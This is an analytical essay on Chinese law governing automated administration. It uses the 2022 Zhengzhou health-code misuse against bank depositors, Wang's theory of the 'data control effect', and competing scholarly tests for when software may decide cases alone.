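In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings. Some travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to pursue the matter, and found that their health codes had turned red. These codes, shown on a phone, rated a person's risk of Covid-19 infection as green, yellow or red, and a red code could stop someone from travelling or going to work.

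Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024) reconstruct the events in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究*, a study of the public reaction on the social network Weibo. Complaints appeared online on 13 June. Zhengzhou's discipline inspection commission opened an inquiry on 17 June, and the city published the results on 22 June. It counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a venue code on entering Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them. The city found that officials in its epidemic command had ordered the red codes without authority, and disciplined five people.

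Applied to Zhengzhou's health code, the five questions give a fairly clear result, though this analysis is not Wang's. The city could lawfully run the code, because Article 13 permits processing to respond to public health emergencies, separately from processing to perform statutory duties. But Liu Junchen, presenting the first draft of the law in 2020, stressed that such emergency processing must still strictly follow the law's rules. The city's authority to restrict people who might be infected did not allow it to restrict people because they wanted their money back.

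The red codes fail the purpose requirement for much the same reason, because having an account at a rural bank is not evidence of infection. This is especially clear for the 871 people outside Zhengzhou, since scanning a picture of a code exposes nobody to a virus. To turn depositors' codes red and leave other travellers alone, somebody also had to connect the health-code system with information about who the depositors were. This is a simple example of the danger of pooling, since the combined records had no legitimate use even though each set did on its own.

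Marking depositors with red codes served no epidemic purpose, so it cannot have been necessary for epidemic control. Preventing disorder at the banks, which an official might offer as a defense, is a different duty with its own legal powers. Ordinary policing would also have restricted far fewer people than the red codes, which still applied when depositors went home.

The depositors received a false signal instead of a notice, and Liang and Liu report that many at first assumed they had crossed paths with an infected person. They might have asked for an explanation under Article 24, which covers automated decisions. In his chapter *China* (2026), Wang writes that this article leaves "automated decision-making" undefined, but Article 73 defines it as the use of software to analyse such things as a person's health and then make a decision. The city could still have replied that officials,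 not the software, chose the depositors.

The official remedy came from inside the government, as Article 68 envisages, and only after the story had spread. On 8 July depositors in Shandong, Liaoning and elsewhere reported red codes again. The city's data bureau blamed a fault during a system upgrade and said it had fixed the problem by eight that evening. This may have been true, but the depositors had no way to check. They could have sued to have the codes corrected and for damages. Article 70 also lets prosecutors sue when unlawful processing harms many people, and the 1,317 depositors affected would seem to be enough.

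Liang and Liu found that public feeling was less negative in July than in June, which they attribute to quicker and more effective official responses. As part of the July response, the authorities announced on the 11th that they would begin advancing the depositors' principal, so the calmer mood is weak evidence that people believed the explanation about the upgrade.

### Liu Shaoyu's risk-based alternative

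Legality questions of this kind work best after something has gone wrong, and Liu would put more effort into prevention. Liu thinks that a strict purpose rule and individual rights to control data are poorly suited to a government whose departments constantly share records, and that citizens rarely use their rights against public bodies. Liu would keep these rights in a secondary role, as tools for limiting risk, and would make the rules depend on how coercive the activity is. Police work would have special rules, while ordinary services could largely follow the rules for companies.

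Agencies would then have to manage risk much as large companies do. Liu wants them to assess new technology before adopting it, train their staff, and appoint someone responsible for personal information. Chinese cities have begun to appoint chief data officers, but mainly to make better use of data. Liu contrasts this with France, where the data protection authority gave 22 local governments four months in 2022 to appoint data protection officers. When a project poses serious and uncertain danger, as with facial recognition or a large central database, Liu would apply a precautionary principle and restrict it unless workable safeguards exist.

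A good assessment of the Zhengzhou system might well have covered who could change a person's code by hand and whether the system recorded such changes. Zhao's questions about consent and necessity would not have led anyone to check this in advance. But Liu would let agencies use data for something other than its original purpose where important interests, such as preventing terrorism, outweigh the risk. An official who saw angry depositors as a threat to public order could have justified the red codes by the same kind of weighing.

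Liu answers that even then the departure must have a basis in law and be proportionate. This is a good answer, but it brings back the legality test. Liu also doubts whether companies can be trusted to manage their own risks and fears that assessments will become paper checklists. The same doubt applies to a city government, where a data protection officer may report to the people who want the data. Liu includes independent regulators among the possible remedies, and a regulator outside the city's chain of command would have been better placed to refuse the order in Zhengzhou.

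## How data and algorithms shift power inside government

Courts and superiors can hold an agency to the law only if they can tell which agency made a decision, and shared software makes this harder. Wang's 2022 article *数治与法治* (government by data and government by law) dealt with the risks to citizens. Zhang Qingbo cites it for the argument that an agency breaks the Personal Information Protection Law's purpose rule if it gathers data first and looks for a use later. Zhang also cites Wang's warning that mass monitoring can intrude on private life and discourage public discussion. In his 2025 article in the *Global Law Review*, Wang argues that the same technology moves power from one government office to another while the law stays the same.

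### From documents to data

Wang treats administration as largely a matter of handling information. For most of history officials did this on paper, and he quotes a Han dynasty writer who said the dynasty held its territory through documents. Paper files also made legal supervision easier. They showed who had handled a case, from the clerk's draft to the director's signature, so a supervisor could check whether each office had acted within its legal powers.

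Software weakens this link. An agency that holds key data gains influence over the agencies that need it. The people who design an algorithm or maintain a database take part in decisions, although organisation law gives them no role. System logs replace the file as the record of what happened, and outsiders can rarely see these logs and many officials cannot read them.

Traditional doctrine barely addresses how data and algorithms shift power inside government. It separates the legal side of an agency (its offices and powers) from the factual side (its staff and equipment), and leaves the factual side mostly to the agency. Under this doctrine, a new computer system has no more legal significance than new desks. Wang objects that, unlike desks, a computer system affects which cases reach an official and what the official can do with them.

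### The data control effect

Wang calls the resulting shift the data control effect (数据控制效应). He defines it as the structural influence of data architecture and algorithmic rules on how power operates inside the administration, whether or not any law authorises that influence. He prefers "effect" to "power" because it describes who can steer whom in practice, and he compares it to a valve that controls the direction and speed of water in a pipe.

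Direct power comes from control over the system. A provincial data centre may have no authority over any permit or fine, but its staff can delay another agency's connection, change the required data format, or restrict access to the data. Control over money and technical resources gives power indirectly. Wang cites German research on towns that have in practice lost the freedom to run their own affairs, because they must digitise and cannot afford to do it their own way.

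Wang describes three features of this effect. First, it is embedded in the system, so a designer can settle much of a decision before any case arrives. Second, it crosses boundaries between levels and departments of government. Third, it is hard to notice, because a ranking rule or a data standard looks like a technical detail. The third feature matters most for the law because people cannot challenge a transfer of power they have not noticed.

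### Outward, up and down, and across

Power shifts from government to private companies when they build and run government systems. Wang calls this the "spillover effect". If a faulty system leads to a wrongful decision, the data supplier, the software contractor and the agency that signed can each blame the others. He also mentions public data platforms that withdraw a service because of a policy change but tell users only that there is a technical fault.

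Danish administrative law offers a test for when outsourcing becomes a transfer of public power. If programmers never settle a legal question while building or running the system, the authority has only bought a technical service. A programmer who enters an income limit taken from a regulation settles no legal question, but one who decides whether a gift from a relative counts as income has interpreted the law. If the authority can neither understand nor closely control how the system produces decisions about citizens, it has transferred public power and needs a statute that clearly allows this.

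Power can move both up and down between levels of government, which Wang calls "convection". Cameras that detect traffic offences have replaced roadside checkpoints and strengthened central supervision. In other cases, enforcement work has moved down to bodies with no legal standing to carry it out.

The best evidence that power moves upward comes from a study Wang cites, Shi Lidong's *自动化行政中的人工干预机制* (2022), on human intervention in automated policing. In Zhuhai, local rules set a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who block traffic by failing to move their cars after an accident, but the provincial platform fixed the fine at 500 yuan. Zhuhai's police could issue penalties only through the platform, so every driver paid the maximum. A court held the penalty unlawful because the police had not weighed the circumstances, according to Fu Chuangyu's *人工智能时代全自动化行政容许性的类型化建构* (2025), an article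 on when the law should permit full automation.

Shi also describes a national system that would not let police print a vehicle's inspection certificate until the owner had cleared any outstanding traffic violations. The road traffic law sets no such condition, which the Supreme People's Court confirmed in 2007. Local police kept losing in court and reporting the problem to the Ministry of Public Security, but the setting stayed, and some could not carry out the judgments against them. The problem probably extends beyond this system. Police in Shenzhen's Futian district found that they had built only ten of the 70 systems their officers used daily.

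Pooling data across departments produces what Wang calls the "intersection effect". On China's "Internet plus supervision" platforms, several regulators can see a company's violations at the same time and all act on them, even in matters that only one of them used to handle. The agency that runs the data hub gains the most power. Wang fears that the principle that powers are set by law (权责法定) will give way to "powers set by data" (权责数定), under which an agency's powers depend on the data it holds and its ability to process them.

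A case that Shi reports from Yunnan shows how the office responsible for a shared record can lose control of it. Someone had used a woman's identity, and the police in one district wrongly entered her in a database of drug users. They deleted the entry when she complained, but by then it had spread to other police systems. She was refused a residence permit and lost her driving licence. The district police asked their superiors three times to remove the remaining entries, without success.

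### Identify and re-authorise

Wang's remedy, "identify and re-authorise" (识别—再授权), is to identify who actually influences decisions and then address their legal authority. One of his examples is a platform that routes applications between departments. Its operator has no vote on the final decision, but the platform's parameters determine which applicants reach the next stage.

Suppose a city uses such a platform for restaurant permits. The food safety and fire departments decide on applications, the city's data bureau runs the platform, and a company wrote the software. Each application gets a risk score, and only those with at least 60 points go forward. The rest go back to the applicants for revision.

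Wang would ask who controls the critical path to the permit, rather than who signs it. That means whoever can decisively influence the steps that lead to it, such as the allocation of resources or the launch of an inspection. Here, that is whoever chose the number 60 and the items that make up the score. If the departments wrote those rules and the company only coded them, the company's role is harmless under the Danish test. But if the company decided that a previous tenant's fire violations should count against a new applicant, it made a legal judgment.

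**Wang would review the arrangement by field and risk.** He accepts central control where speed and large amounts of data matter most, citing research on coal mining. Where decisions closely affect individual rights or involve value judgments, he wants local officials to keep their discretion. He would also compare each agency's legal powers with its data access and platform permissions, so that no agency can do more on the platform than the law allows. In the restaurant case, software can safely check whether a form is complete. The decision about whether an applicant is too risky to be heard should go back to the departments, because it affects someone's livelihood.

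Shifts of power that pass review should be authorised, and those that fail should be corrected. A unit that only cleans data or provides technical support could work under an ordinary administrative document. A unit that affects fundamental rights, or leaves another agency with almost no discretion, needs a clear basis in law, rules made by the legislature, and internal checks such as an independent technical review office. The 60-point threshold needs the same legal basis and checks, because it keeps some applications from reaching the departments, which therefore cannot approve them.

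Wang wants the law to identify platforms whose technical standards shape decisions, so that they can be held responsible when something goes wrong. He would also define the duties of data engineers and algorithm designers in civil service law. The data bureau would then be responsible for the threshold, and the departments for the permits they refuse.

The order of these steps matters because re-authorising first would make lawful whatever the engineers had built. With a review before re-authorisation, the vehicle inspection setting would fail because it contradicted a statute, and the ministry would have to remove it. But Wang leaves identification to legislatures and agencies in general, and a city government that is proud of its platform has little reason to report that its data bureau has become too powerful. He usefully suggests looking at where officials refuse to share data or work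 around a platform, since they tend to resist where they are losing control.

### Making the shift visible

Much of this depends on people being able to see what the software does. Inside government, Wang would give each official a real-name account with permissions that match the post, and have the system log every operation. Agencies would have to explain algorithmic decisions to the public in terms people can follow. Each agency would publish an annual report on its digital powers, its use of data and the risks, and legislatures would review new platforms before they launch.

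The logs would help an investigator more than they would help the rejected restaurant owner, who first needs to learn that a threshold exists. Zhang Qingbo makes a more specific proposal, in which agencies would regularly publish a list of the decisions they automate, with reasons for each, and answer the comments they receive. Before an unfavourable decision, the system would send the person a plain explanation of the factors it uses and their weights. The owner could then argue about the previous tenant's violations before losing the permit.

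Wang also wants the public and the media to have wider access to government data so they can act as an outside check. He wants local governments to have a say as well, and points to Germany, which amended its constitution in 2009 to let the federation and the states cooperate on information technology. A joint council now sets common standards. In tax administration, the German states share a software platform but keep day-to-day enforcement. A similar arrangement might have given Zhuhai's police a way to get the fixed fine changed.

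Wang proposes better ways for courts to review algorithms and more public-interest litigation by prosecutors, because an individual suit is expensive and seldom addresses a fault that affects thousands of people. Shi adds that people should be able to sue the agency that designed or maintains a system, as well as the local office that used it. This fits Wang's theory well, since it makes the body with actual control a defendant. Shi would even have courts dismiss a suit against the local office alone if the fault lay entirely in the system and the plaintiff refused the judge's advice to change the defendant. That seems harsh on a plaintiff who cannot inspect the system.

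### When software may decide alone

Chinese law has no general rule on which decisions an agency may automate completely. The right to refuse a purely automated decision, in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, protects only individuals, so a restaurant company could not use it. Nor does that right determine what agencies may automate. Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, covers evidence from cameras and similar equipment. Agencies must use such equipment in accordance with laws and administrative regulations, check it legally and technically, and publish its location. Someone must also review a recording before it can support a penalty. The article does not cover how the agency then sets the fine.

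Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, an article on the legal basis of automated administration, sorts systems by whether they go beyond what the law has already authorised. A system does so if it takes the decision away from the agency or interferes with people's rights in a new way. The legal basis a system needs depends on which type it is.

| What the system does | Example | Basis Li Qing requires |
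|---|---|---|
| Advises officials, with no new interference | Software that suggests a penalty | The agency's own review |
| Assists officials and collects personal information | Traffic cameras | A law, regulation or government rule |
| Assists officials and reduces procedural rights | The national traffic police app | A law, administrative regulation or local regulation |
| Replaces officials and grants a benefit | Shenzhen's instant approvals | The applicant's consent |
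| Replaces officials and restricts rights | Singapore's electronic road charges | Fresh authority from the legislation that created the power |

The scheme is clear, but Li Qing's treatment of cameras is hard to reconcile with Article 41, which mentions only laws and administrative regulations. The first row also looks too lenient given the Zhuhai case. An official who can print only one amount still handles the case but no longer decides the fine, unlike an official who can ignore a suggested amount. Li Qing's own test would move the Zhuhai platform out of that row, but only if someone checked how officers used it, as Wang's first step requires.

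Fu is more open to automation and ties the legal requirements to how the software reaches its result. In Fu's view, consent is enough where the law leaves no discretion, or where an official has already made the difficult judgment. For example, Shenzhen certifies someone as "high-level talent" before software approves the transfer of the person's household registration to the city. Software that directly applies an agency's discretion guidelines needs a basis in legislation, though Fu would let the State Council and ministries supply it by interpreting existing law. Machine learning needs a statute that specifies its purpose, conditions and method.

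Fu tried the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on a real case from Gansu, in which a small company had left about 4,000 tonnes of coal uncovered. DeepSeek proposed a fine of 65,000 yuan, 35% more than the actual fine of 48,000 yuan, though Fu considers the two fairly close. One case cannot show how reliable such a system would be, and today's models are much stronger than those of early 2025. Fu asks whether a legislature has agreed to let software exercise the power, and better accuracy would not answer that question.

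Zhang Qingbo would limit full automation more strictly, excluding detention and any decision that involves discretion or substantial interpretation. This is close to German law, which allows fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and no discretion is involved. Even for routine decisions, he would let people refuse automation under Article 24 if the effect passed a threshold, such as a certain sum of money or the closure of a business.

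Qi Yanping (2025), in the abstract of *行政法治的数智化法理*, sees more promise in removing the official from the encounter. Qi argues that enforcement through a screen continues a long shift from subjective to objective law enforcement. Qi considers it legitimate if the systems are safe, the scales for exercising discretion are scientific, and society accepts algorithms applying the rules.

This argument has some merit, since a driver has no reason to prefer an officer who fines friends less. Fu likewise argues that rigid results come from badly drafted guidelines, which cause the same injustice when applied on paper. But an officer working on paper can depart from a bad guideline and explain why, which the officers in Zhuhai could not do. Wang's position is closer to Zhang Qingbo's, because he wants to move disputed matters that depend on circumstances from the platforms back to front-line staff.

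### How far the argument holds

Wang's article is conceptual. It contains no measurements of its own and takes its examples from other people's research. The cases Shi collected support its argument, but they are disputes that reached court, so they cannot show how often software displaces an official's judgment. Some also have a simpler explanation, since a ministry could impose unlawful conditions on local police long before it had computers. Software probably made the order harder to disobey, which is a narrower claim than saying it created a new kind of power.

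Wang acknowledges that digitisation does not always centralise power. He cites scholars who think it weakens hierarchy, and a study of police data specialists who acted more as advisers than as commanders in less centralised organisations. These concessions make the theory more accurate but harder to test, because almost any change will fit if power may shift up, down, outward or sideways. A firmer test would compare how often officials departed from the standard outcome before and after a platform was introduced.

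The Chinese version of his abstract also describes the danger as administrative power becoming concentrated and losing its boundaries, while the English version refers to a trend towards "centralized and authoritarian governance". The Chinese has no equivalent of "authoritarian", though the difference may only be a translator's choice. In any case, the article's proposals concern lawful authority and accountability within the existing system.

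Wang lists large AI models among the technologies entering administration but makes no separate proposal for them. His argument still applies to them, perhaps with more force. Fu notes that local governments were connecting DeepSeek to their systems by early 2025, and few of them could explain how such a model weighs the facts of a case. Under the Danish test, an agency that let such a model decide a case would need clear statutory authority. China may yet legislate on AI. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).
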